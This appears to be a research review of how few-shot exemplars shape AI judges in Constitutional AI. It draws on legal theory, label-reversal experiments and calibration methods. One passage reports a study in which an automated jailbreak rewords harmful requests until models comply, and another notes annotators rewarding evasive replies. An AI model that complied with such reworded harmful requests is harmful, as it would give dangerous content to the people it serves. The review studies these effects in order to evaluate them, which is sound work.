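*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such principles leave open to interpretation. The researchers rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution as rules that apply to a single answer, and asked five open models whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about universal equality and one about benefiting humanity, the figure was above 85%.

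Their measure of disagreement is the entropy of the verdicts. With $P(y)$ the share of models that give verdict $y$,

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log P(y)$$

Entropy, in bits, is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. He and colleagues added an instruction on how to interpret the five rules with the most disagreement, for instance narrowly or according to their purpose. Entropy was at or near its highest for all five rules without such an instruction, but which instructions lowered it depended on the rule.

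The experiment varies the judge and holds the rule fixed, so it doesn't test whether different principles agree about one case. The rewriting may also have inflated the disagreement. A judge applying the original principle picks which of two answers better supports equality, and it can usually find some basis for choosing. The rewritten rule instead requires it to decide whether a single answer "clearly" recognises a right to equality, which is an odd test for a reply on an unrelated subject. Still, the essay outline has the same problem. When a principle has no clear bearing on the case, something else determines the verdict, and in He and colleagues' experiment it was each model's tendencies.

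### Why rules might need cases

H. L. A. Hart called this gap "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that the general words in legal rules clearly apply to some cases but leave others undecided. His well-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it also covers a bicycle, a pram or an ambulance responding to a heart attack. Definitions give only limited help, because they also consist of general words.

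Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, applies this to constitutions for AI. In Hart's account, a judge facing an unclear case has to use discretion, and the decision then becomes a precedent for the next dispute over the same word. As precedents accumulate, people can judge a new case by how close it is to several old ones. Caputo objects that current constitutional methods have no such mechanism and leave the model to interpret the principles. He overlooks the exemplars, which are a rudimentary mechanism of this kind. He proposes a much fuller version, in which a member of the public endorses principles, a model generates applications of each one, and the person marks the applications that match what they meant.

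Caputo also draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that people often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about why. Sunstein called these "incompletely theorized agreements". On a charitable reading, the fixed verdicts are results that supporters of all 16 principles could accept for their own reasons. This reading fits the Hitler persona well but not the essay outline, where most of the principles have no bearing on the choice, so their supporters have nothing to agree on.

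Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that following a rule rests in the end on training and shared practice. He imagines a pupil who correctly writes the series 2, 4, 6, 8 up to 1,000, then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists on having gone on in the same way. The earlier steps don't rule this out, because they fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that" as well as they fit "add 2". A teacher could give the pupil a further rule for interpreting the first, but the pupil could misapply that one too.

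If the argument shows that principles are incomplete, it shows that exemplars are too, so adding exemplars would not complete the principles. The pupil had plenty of examples and still went wrong, because six decided cases are compatible with any number of rules for the seventh. The drugs ruling, for example, fits both "prefer the answer with a warning" and "prefer the answer with less detail".

Hart recognised this too. He describes a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy may wonder whether it matters which hand he uses, how quickly he does it, or where he puts the hat. Another father states that men must take off their hats in church, which leaves fewer such questions open but doesn't settle them all. Hart concluded that rules and precedents both have an open texture. An exemplar with a written reason is partly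 a precedent and partly a rule, since it shows a case and states which feature of the case mattered.

Wittgenstein's own answer suggests why a few exemplars might still work well. A pretrained model has read a huge amount of human text and already continues most series the way people do. If so, an exemplar only has to show which of the few interpretations a person would find natural is meant, not rule out every strange one. For example, it might show whether a warning or a level of detail counts for more.

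The legal analogy has a weak point, however, because nothing binds a language model to follow an exemplar. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) starts from an old dictionary definition of precedent as something later cases may take as an "example or rule", and stresses that precedent can bind a judge to follow a decision that the judge thinks wrong. A language model can't cite the case about drugs, distinguish it or overrule it, and a researcher can't tell from a label whether the exemplar influenced it. Caputo considers the training data as a whole to be the closest thing to precedent in AI.

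### Tests of alignment by precedent

Several researchers have tried to use cases deliberately. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose building a collection of decided cases for AI systems to consult. They began with 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI, many from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered which kind of response would suit each question: a content warning, a refusal, general information, a specific answer or a follow-up question. The experts also identified the facts their choice depended on. For a question about a mobile game company that sells user data, these included where the company operates, whether children play the game, and whether advertisers also collect data.

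GPT-4 then wrote variants of each question that changed one such fact at a time. In one variant the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public would rate the possible responses to each variant. The ratings would show which facts change the verdict, which no single exemplar can show. The paper discusses how a repository could help with alignment but doesn't measure an effect on a model. Feng and colleagues note that a case makes a weak precedent if it lacks key details or if people don't hold firm views about the outcome. Anthropic's parenting exemplar might well be weak for the second reason.

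In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) ran an experiment comparing decisions based on written rules with decisions based on past cases, for three Reddit communities that moderate comments and two groups of people who rate posts for toxicity. For each new case, a program retrieved the 15 most similar past cases. A person or a language model marked which of these were genuine precedents, and the verdicts in the marked cases determined the final decision. The researchers then checked this decision against what the community or group had decided.

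Precedents led to higher accuracy than rules in four of the five groups, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points for language models and 16.0 to 23.3 for people. The fifth group was a forum with unusually lenient moderators, where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The difference there was not statistically significant for either models or people.

These large effects support the claim that decided cases carry judgments which written rules leave out, but they don't show that exemplars in a judge's prompt have the same effect. Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants to decide freely after looking at the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. On the lenient forum, oddly, they were better by 20 points. So for people, most of the benefit came from having to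 follow the precedents rather than from seeing them. An exemplar in Constitutional AI is also non-binding, but Chen and Zhang did not test free decisions with language models, because all the precedents together would not fit in the prompt.

The number and relevance of exemplars also matter. Chen and Zhang's program searched for precedents that resembled the case at hand, while Bai and colleagues gave the judge the same six exemplars for every question. When Chen and Zhang simulated smaller searches, accuracy was unpredictable with only one or three cases. It levelled off at three cases for one group, five for another and about ten for a third.

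In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of a model with a constitution. They gave three open models either a long, detailed safety code or a few simple rules with illustrative cases, and had the models reason about each request before answering. These scores measure harmful content in the answers, and lower is better. The jailbreak is an automated attack that rewords a harmful request until the model complies.

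| Model | Prompt | Plain harmful requests | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No safety prompt | 0.64 | 38.41 |
| | Long code | 2.28 | 63.78 |
| | Simple rules and cases | 0.00 | 58.22 |
| Llama-3-70B | No safety prompt | 1.20 | 31.59 |
| | Long code | 0.52 | 50.05 |
| | Simple rules and cases | 0.24 | 48.00 |
| Deepthought-8B | No safety prompt | 7.02 | 69.31 |
| | Long code | 1.20 | 41.19 |
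| | Simple rules and cases | 0.24 | 38.50 |

The version with cases was safer than the long code every time, but under this attack both Llama models were safest with no safety prompt. When Jin and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on the resulting reasoning, the version with cases was again safer than the long code, and it also answered harmless questions better.

Jin and colleagues conclude that illustrative cases are preferable to rigid codes, but their prompt with cases also has much shorter rules. They suggest that a long code makes a model focus on the dangers it lists and neglect the rest. Shortening the code might fix that without any cases. A third prompt, with the shorter rules and no cases, would have separated the effect of the cases from the effect of shortening the rules.

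### How much eleven cases can settle

Bai and colleagues write in their discussion that a small number of very high-quality human demonstrations of reasoning could "improve and focus performance". This is closer to the view that exemplars are human rulings than to the paper's reason for using exemplars in the first stage, which was to stop the model from confusing its roles.

The published set nevertheless contains little judgment. Each of the six comparisons ends in A or B, so the verdicts contain at most six bits of information, and fewer if the principles already make some verdicts likely. A verdict that a reader of the principles would have predicted with probability $p$ adds $-\log_2 p$ bits. Suppose that such a reader would be 95% sure of the right answer in four of the cases and 50% sure in the cases of the parent and the essay outline. The first four would add about 0.07 bits each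 and the other two one bit each, for a total of about 2.3 bits.

The written reasons hold more information. They total just under 300 words, and a single clause can decide many future cases, such as one that takes "harmless" to mean leaving out details on how to attack people. The critiques and revisions from the first stage are longer still and have no fixed set of outcomes, so it would make little sense to count their bits in the same way. How much a reason adds also depends on whether the model applies it to other cases, which a reader can't tell from the prompt.

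The exemplars' limited coverage is a more serious problem. The second-stage judge labels answers to red-team prompts, but two of its six exemplars, the parent and the essay outline, are ordinary requests for help. These are also the two cases where the principles give the least guidance. None of the six is about fraud, hacking, self-harm or medical advice. If the judge that reasons labelled the full set of comparisons, it had one exemplar for roughly every 30,000 labels.

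## What a model takes from an exemplar: format, verdict or proportion

An AI judge might use the verdict in an exemplar, only its format, or only the proportion of each verdict across the prompt, such as when most exemplars have the verdict A. Researchers have separated these influences mainly in text classification, where they can change an exemplar's label without changing the rest of the prompt. A typical prompt contains a few film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", then a new review for the model to label.

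### Random labels

The best-known experiment supports the format view. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 exemplars, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

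Changing or removing other parts of the exemplars lowered performance more. When random English words replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative", models that predict the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Exemplars with only texts or only labels were little or no better than no exemplars. Min and colleagues concluded that exemplars mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which labels exist and how to lay out the answer. The model learns which label fits which text during pretraining.

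*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) describes a similar result for models that process audio. With shuffled labels, the models kept to the required output format as reliably as before, but their speech transcripts got worse, presumably because knowing the format doesn't help a model work out what was said.

The random-label experiment provides limited evidence because of its design. When a question has two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, so the exemplars teach no rule rather than a wrong one. A model that can already recognize a positive review can still do so. When Min and colleagues used exemplars with only wrong labels, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification, but a model specially trained to use exemplars kept over 90% of their benefit.

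### Why a second team found the opposite

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment with GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets. They fitted a straight line to accuracy $y$ against the percentage $q$ of exemplars with correct labels:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 q$$

The slope $\beta_1$ averaged 0.309 in their set-up, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. At that rate, going from all correct labels to half correct would lower accuracy by about 15 points, far more than the 2.6 that Min and colleagues found. The slope was 0.815 for a hate-speech dataset and slightly negative for some others.

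The two sets of results are compatible. Min and colleagues reported averages over datasets, which hide a large effect on one task behind small effects on others. They also included datasets on which the models did badly even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much. And half of their tests used the "channel" method, which scores each label by how probable it makes the text. Yoo and colleagues found that this method is less sensitive to wrong labels than the direct method, which uses the probability of the label given the text. The AI judge in Constitutional AI uses the direct method, so the results showing greater sensitivity to wrong labels are more applicable to it.

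Part of the effect on the hate speech dataset came from the proportion of labels. The two labels are not equally common, so reversing every label also reversed their proportions. The researchers therefore repeated the test on several imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The slope fell but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so the individual verdicts mattered as well as the proportion.

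Yoo and colleagues also found that wrong labels did less damage when the prompt described the task in more detail. If this holds for AI judges, writing out the principle in full should weaken the influence of the exemplars.

### Reversed labels

A stronger test reverses every label, so the exemplars show the opposite of the usual rule. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, did this on six tasks with two or more model sizes from each of five families. They left the test labels unchanged, so a model that followed the exemplars perfectly would score close to zero. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models barely changed, and the GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not below it.

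This helps explain the random-label result. GPT-3 was the largest model Min and colleagues tested, and their models may have been too weak to learn a rule that contradicted what they learned in pretraining.

Wei and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after extra training to follow instructions. With reversed labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. Most judges today have had similar training, but it may not keep them from following exemplars that conflict with what they have already learned, since text-davinci-002 had also been trained on instructions and still followed the reversed labels.

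Another of their experiments is probably more informative for a constitution. They replaced "positive" and "negative" with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn the rule only from the exemplars. Large models did almost as well as with ordinary labels, and small models did much worse. Researchers who write exemplars for a judge usually want to settle cases that the principle leaves open, and rarely want to override what the model knows. In those open cases the model's own view is weaker, so the exemplars can influence it more easily.

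Learning a reversed rule probably does not require a large model. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that reversed labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse. They measured probabilities as well as final answers, which matters for soft labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that several models with only 1 to 2 billion weights learned reversed labels on some tasks.

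*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes the opposite about small models, partly because the models never gave an answer that matched both the true label and the reversed one. No answer could match both when there are only two labels, so this is not evidence for the conclusion. The useful finding is that the models followed the reversed labels in about half of cases (51.6% and 52.6% on two sets of film reviews), which is what guessing would produce.

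There are fewer direct tests of current models. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus had to predict positions in a network from a record of random walks through it, with little or no room to reason. All three improved substantially with exemplars, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 of them. Accuracy was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the walks in the final question, so the models weren't just ruling out options. Strong models can evidently learn more than a format from exemplars. However, the task did not involve values, and the experiment did not reverse any verdicts.

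*From Harm to Help* (2025) describes how models that reason in writing can also copy intermediate steps, and sometimes the conclusion, from an exemplar that shares many words with the new question. In one case, the exemplar and the new problem both used the digits 1 to 8. The model copied a step that split the digits into two groups, although the new problem was about divisibility by 22. A judge could make the same mistake with a hand-written reason, for example by applying the reasoning from Anthropic's drugs case to any question that mentions drugs.

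### Exemplars against written definitions

The closest parallel to a constitution with exemplars is a codebook, in which social scientists define the categories they want annotators to use. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow these definitions by shuffling them among the category names. "Rally", for instance, might come with the definition of a different kind of protest. A model that applied the codebook as written would use the names in their new senses.

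The three datasets cover protests in the United States (8 categories), political violence in Pakistan (12) and sentences from party manifestos (49). The table gives results for Mistral-7B. The last three columns show F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, from a separate test with the normal definitions.

| Dataset | Followed the shuffled definition | Kept the original meaning | Score with definitions only | Score with exemplars only | Score with both |
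|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 0.658 | 0.710 | 0.677 |
| Political violence | 12.9% | 20.9% | 0.548 | 0.778 | 0.774 |
| Manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 0.404 | 0.555 | 0.551 |

The model seldom followed the shuffled definitions. Once it had relevant exemplars, the normal definitions did not improve its score. Fine-tuning on human labels mostly strengthened the original meanings and did not reliably make the model follow the definitions more.

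Mishra and colleagues kept the exemplar texts fixed and changed only their labels. The model's predictions moved towards the new labels, and written definitions reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. When the exemplars and the shuffled definitions agreed, the model followed the new scheme much more often. So exemplar verdicts can convey a labelling scheme that a model would not pick up from definitions alone.

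This may not apply to AI judges, for two reasons. First, shuffling definitions asks a model to use a familiar word in the wrong sense, which no constitution does. Second, the exemplars were the training cases most similar to each new text, but few of Anthropic's six fixed exemplars will resemble the case at hand. On the two datasets with large gains, a simple program that copied the most common label among those similar cases achieved 74–93% of the improvement. Random exemplars made the scores worse.

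### Proportion and order

The number and position of the labels in exemplars can also influence a model, whatever the cases are about. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured the label that appeared most often in the prompt (majority label bias) and the label that appeared last (recency bias). Recency bias could outweigh majority label bias. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Both biases would favour B in Anthropic's prompt for the judge that reasons, where B wins four of the six cases, including the last.

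Changing only the order of one set of four exemplars could therefore move accuracy on film reviews between 54.3% and 93.4%. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four exemplars on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and found none that worked well in general. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next largest. With most of the bad orders, the model gave one label far too often.

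The effect on accuracy is now much smaller. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-nano and models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on ten selections of exemplars, each in ten orders. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across selections. For GPT-5-nano, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0. They did not test the full GPT-5 or any Claude model. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual labels change, for example when a new order corrects ten labels and spoils ten others.

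Very unbalanced labels can still sharply reduce accuracy, at least in small models. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six base models of up to 8 billion parameters eight exemplars, all labelled "cat", and then tested them on descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was between 0 and 12%, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were. The paper also confirmed that random labels do little harm. In one model, the correct answer could be read from the middle layers nearly every time, but the later layers replaced it.

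When Liu used a mixture of five nonsense words as labels, the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This supports Min and colleagues' point that exemplars define the set of possible answers. The gap shrank to 18 points for one small Llama model in its normal chat format, so chat models may be less vulnerable.

The label of a single exemplar can affect a model's results. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 usually did best with an exemplar in which the sentence did follow, while the label had no significant effect on Mistral.

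### The push from the exemplars as a number

A simple model of the judge helps to separate these influences. The odds of option A are its probability divided by the probability of B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are zero at 50%, positive if A is ahead and negative if B is. Let $s$ be the judge's evidence for A, which comes from the principle and the two answers, and let $b$ be the push from the exemplars. The label is then

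$$p_A = \sigma(s + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s+b)}}$$

where $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns log-odds back into a probability.

The form is a simplification, but it fits much of the evidence. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that the biases in GPT-3 usually amounted to a simple shift in its output. With one prompt, the model called too many reviews positive, and raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the shift as a prior, meaning the probability of each label given the exemplars but not the new case. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) interprets the shift in a yes-or-no AI judge the same way.

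Suppose two answers are equally good, so $s = 0$, and most exemplars have the verdict A, which gives a push of $b = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The label for A is then $\sigma(0.69) = 0.67$ instead of 0.5, because of the letters in the exemplars.

### Measuring the push and subtracting it

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. They kept the exemplars and replaced the new case with an empty input such as "N/A". An empty input contains no evidence, so $s$ should be zero and any remaining preference is the push. In their example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, which corresponds to $b = \ln(0.618/0.382) \approx 0.48$.

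They then divided each label's probability by its probability for the empty input, $p^0$. For two options this is the same as subtracting $b$ from the log-odds:

$$\frac{p_A / p_A^0}{p_B / p_B^0} = \frac{e^{s+b}}{e^{b}} = e^{s}$$

In the tied case, the empty input would also get 67 to 33, and the corrected split would be 50 to 50. The method raised GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news stories from 61.0% to 85.9% with four exemplars. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that several later methods follow the same scheme and differ only in the reference point they subtract. One takes it from random words and another from the average over a batch of cases.

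All of these methods depend on a good estimate of $b$. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found that calibration greatly raised accuracy but still left large differences between exemplar orders. In Liu's experiments, where every exemplar had the same label, about 40 points of the gap remained after calibration, so a constant shift can't fully explain the gap there. *Surprise Calibration* points out that the push may also vary from case to case. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) adds that the estimate can be inaccurate when the input has several sentences. A judge's input is a whole conversation with two answers, and it isn't obvious what an empty version of that would be.

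### Asking twice

When a judge compares two answers, researchers can instead correct for the push without estimating it. They ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common remedy for judges that favour one position. Researchers then either record a tie if the two verdicts disagree or average the probabilities.

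In the tied case, the push is still towards the letter A after the swap, but A now labels the other answer. The first answer gets 0.67 in one order and 0.33 in the other, so its average is 0.50.

Averaging also preserves the verdict when the answers are not tied, because the average of $\sigma(s+b)$ and $\sigma(s-b)$ is above one half exactly when $s$ is above zero, whatever the size of $b$. However, it weakens the soft label. When $s = 1$, the label should be 0.73. The average is 0.71 with $b = \ln 2$ and only 0.52 with $b = 4$, where the verdict is still correct but the label contains almost no information. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would avoid this loss. Neither kind of averaging helps a judge that rates a single answer as acceptable or not, because there is nothing to swap.

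### A push towards a kind of answer

If the letters in the exemplars are balanced but the more cautious answer always wins, the push favours the cautious answer, whichever letter it has. In a new case where the evidence is slightly against the cautious answer, with $s = -0.5$, its label without the push would be $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$, and it would lose. With a push of $\ln 2$, the label is $\sigma(0.19) = 0.55$, and it wins.

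Swapping the answers changes nothing, because the push moves with the cautious answer. It gets 0.55 in both orders, and the average is 0.55. If $b_{\text{letter}}$ is the push towards the letter A and $b_{\text{content}}$ the push towards caution, the log-odds for the cautious answer are

$$s + b_{\text{content}} + b_{\text{letter}} \ \text{ in one order}, \qquad s + b_{\text{content}} - b_{\text{letter}} \ \text{ in the other.}$$

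Their average is $s + b_{\text{content}}$. The rule that records disagreements as ties also fails, because the two verdicts agree and the result looks reliable when it isn't.

Calibration with an empty input also misses this push. Neither option is cautious when both are blank, so the measured push is zero. A researcher could average the log-odds for the cautious answer over many cases and subtract that, but the average also reflects how often the cautious answer really is better. To separate the two, the researcher would need to know the right proportion of cautious answers in advance, which is a value judgment.

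| Influence of the exemplars | Swap and average | Calibrate on an empty input |
|---|---|---|
| More As than Bs, or an A at the end | Cancels, with slightly weaker soft labels | Removes most of it if the estimate is good |
| The same letter in every exemplar | Cancels, but labels may end up near 50% | Probably removes only part |
| Verdicts that favour one kind of answer | Remains | Remains |

Yoo and colleagues found that calibration made models less sensitive to wrong labels in the exemplars. In their experiments, wrong labels could also change the proportions, which calibration can correct, so this finding need not contradict the last row.

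The usual corrections therefore remove accidental effects of layout but keep the effect of the exemplars' verdicts. A researcher would want this if those verdicts are good and deliberate. Careless verdicts can go unnoticed, because the prompt can still be balanced and the model's labels consistent. To detect their effect, the researcher has to change the exemplars' verdicts and see whether the model's labels change too.

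## How far AI labels move when the exemplars change

Published experiments have tested only indirectly how much an AI judge's labels change when its exemplars change. Researchers have varied how many exemplars the judge sees, which ones it sees, and how many of them end in acceptance. Most measured only how often the judge agreed with people, which is a poor guide to how many labels changed.

### From no exemplars to eight

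Lee and colleagues ran the comparison closest to Constitutional AI. Their judge, a Google model called PaLM 2 Large that was trained to follow instructions, compared 3,000 to 4,000 pairs of answers for each of three tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful replies and harmless replies. The base prompt essentially asked which answer was better, and the detailed prompt resembled the instructions given to human raters. In a third version, the judge also reasoned in writing before it chose, and each exemplar included sample reasoning. The table shows the judge's percentage agreement with humans.

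| Prompt | Exemplars | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| | 1 | 76.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| | 2 | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| | 1 | 76.2 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| | 2 | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| | 8 | 69.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 0 | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| | 1 | 77.4 | 67.4 | 69.9 |
| | 2 | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |

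With the base prompt, two exemplars slightly lowered agreement on summaries and helpfulness and raised it by 2.7 points on harmlessness. (The paper's text puts the best gain on harmlessness at 1.7 points, but 69.4% and 72.1% are 2.7 points apart, so the text probably contains a slip.)

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. If two prompts give different labels for a share $d$ of $n$ pairs, the standard error of the change in agreement is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 3,500 pairs, that is 0.5 points if 10% of the labels changed and 0.9 points if 30% did. The 0.4-point fall on summaries is within the range of chance, and the 1.0-point fall on helpfulness might be too, but the gain on harmlessness is probably real.

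A bias towards one option's label can't easily explain the 7.6-point drop on summaries with eight exemplars, because Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also checked that the prompts fitted into the model's context. They suggest that exemplars can distract a judge that already understands the task. Alternatively, the winning summaries in the exemplars may have shared a feature, such as their length, that the judge began to favour.

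Exemplars had little room to improve the judge's labels on summaries. An earlier study had estimated that human annotators agree with one another on 73–77% of these comparisons, and the judge's agreement with humans was already in that range without exemplars.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether they had picked bad exemplars. They ran the base prompt for summaries ten times, each time with a different randomly chosen exemplar. The best run scored 76.1%, the same as with no exemplar, so a better choice would probably not have helped. But they report only the best of the ten scores, so we don't know how much the scores varied. They also ran this check only on summaries, not on harmlessness, the task where exemplars helped.

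### The same comparison with newer judges

In 2023, a handful of exemplars seemed able to replace large sets of human labels. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) assembled the 162 legal tasks in *LEGALBENCH* on that basis. Because a model needed only a few labelled demonstrations per task, legal professionals could write new tasks instead of annotating training data.

Tests on recent judges show no such general benefit. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, asked when a model could stand in for one of several human annotators. They took three human labels for each item, replaced one with the judge's label, and measured how much the agreement within the panel changed. Their measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If $R_h$ is the agreement of the all-human panel and $R_m$ that of the mixed one, the judge passes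 when the data support

$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

at the 5% significance level. In other words, the judge may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If people agree at 0.60, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, in 201 combinations. Judges passed in 37.3% of these without exemplars and in 35.3% with five. Some models changed much more than this, and in opposite directions. Gemini-3.1 Pro rose from passing on 65% of its datasets without exemplars to 80% with them, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 41% to 29%. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed at 41%.

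The full results show where exemplars helped. Each cell gives the agreement of the mixed panel without exemplars and then with five.

| Dataset (human agreement) | Gemini-3.1 Pro | Gemini-3.7 Flash | Gemini-3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations (0.20) | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.16 → 0.19 |
| Preferences between answers (0.28) | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.32 → 0.26 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.24 |
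| Moral judgments (0.38) | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.43 | 0.41 → 0.40 | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.36 → 0.32 |
| Ratings of summaries (0.60) | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.57 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Loneliness (0.90) | 0.57 → 0.69 | 0.56 → 0.65 | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.59 | 0.41 → 0.61 |

With exemplars, all five judges improved on safety, and none improved on preferences or summaries. Lee and colleagues had found the same pattern with a much older model. The five judges' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the changes on these three datasets are small for 300 items and the judges' prompts may well have contained the same exemplars. On several other datasets, including one on hate speech, exemplars helped some judges and hurt others.

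Omar and colleagues also varied the number of randomly chosen exemplars from zero to fifteen on five of the datasets. In most cases, little changed beyond three to five exemplars. The number mattered more on a dataset about irony, and on one about synthetic speech quality, two of the Gemini judges were still improving at fifteen.

Exemplars may interfere with models that reason at length before they answer. *MedUPS* (2026), a study of diagnosis in uncommon medical cases, reports that five exemplars with answers but no reasoning lowered accuracy for every open model and for both frontier variants. According to the study, the bare answers probably led the models to give short outputs with too little reasoning. Accuracy fell most where a model reasoned most without exemplars. Diagnosis is a different task from judging, but exemplars that give only a verdict, such as "A", could have the same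 effect on a reasoning judge. Adding written reasons to the exemplars, as Bai and colleagues did, might prevent this. It brought no gain for PaLM 2, however, and the model's agreement on harmlessness fell slightly.

### Values or annotators' habits

The gain on harmlessness matters most for a constitution. The judge may have learned something about harm from the exemplars, or it may have learned how this dataset's annotators tended to choose. Lee and colleagues took their pairs from Anthropic's public data, in which annotators had picked the safer of two replies. Bai and colleagues later complained that Anthropic's crowdworkers also tended to reward evasive replies. The exemplars probably came from the same data. If the evasive reply wins in one of them, a judge that learns this preference will agree with the annotators more often, even if it is no better at identifying harm.

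Two details slightly favour the explanation from habits. The detailed instructions raised agreement on harmlessness by only 0.7 points over the base prompt, while a single exemplar raised it by 2.3. Guidelines for raters normally describe the value but not the raters' unspoken habits, so the exemplar may have supplied those habits. The gain also vanished when the exemplars included written reasons, which should convey a value better than bare verdicts do. Neither point is strong, and a judge that reasons in writing differs in other ways too.

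*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) describes prompts with one exemplar for each possible label, each a case on which human evaluators had agreed. These exemplars barely improved agreement with humans in general. The paper singles out one exception, the fluency of summaries, where Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.57%. A model that writes fluent English can presumably recognise it, so agreement of only 4.5% suggests that the model was using the rating scale differently from the evaluators. A few exemplars would convey the evaluators' convention by showing which number people give to a normal, well-written summary.

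The loneliness dataset in Omar and colleagues' experiments may be a similar case. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels. The five AI judges did not match them, but exemplars helped all five. Annotators who agree this closely are probably applying a shared scheme, and the exemplars conveyed part of it.

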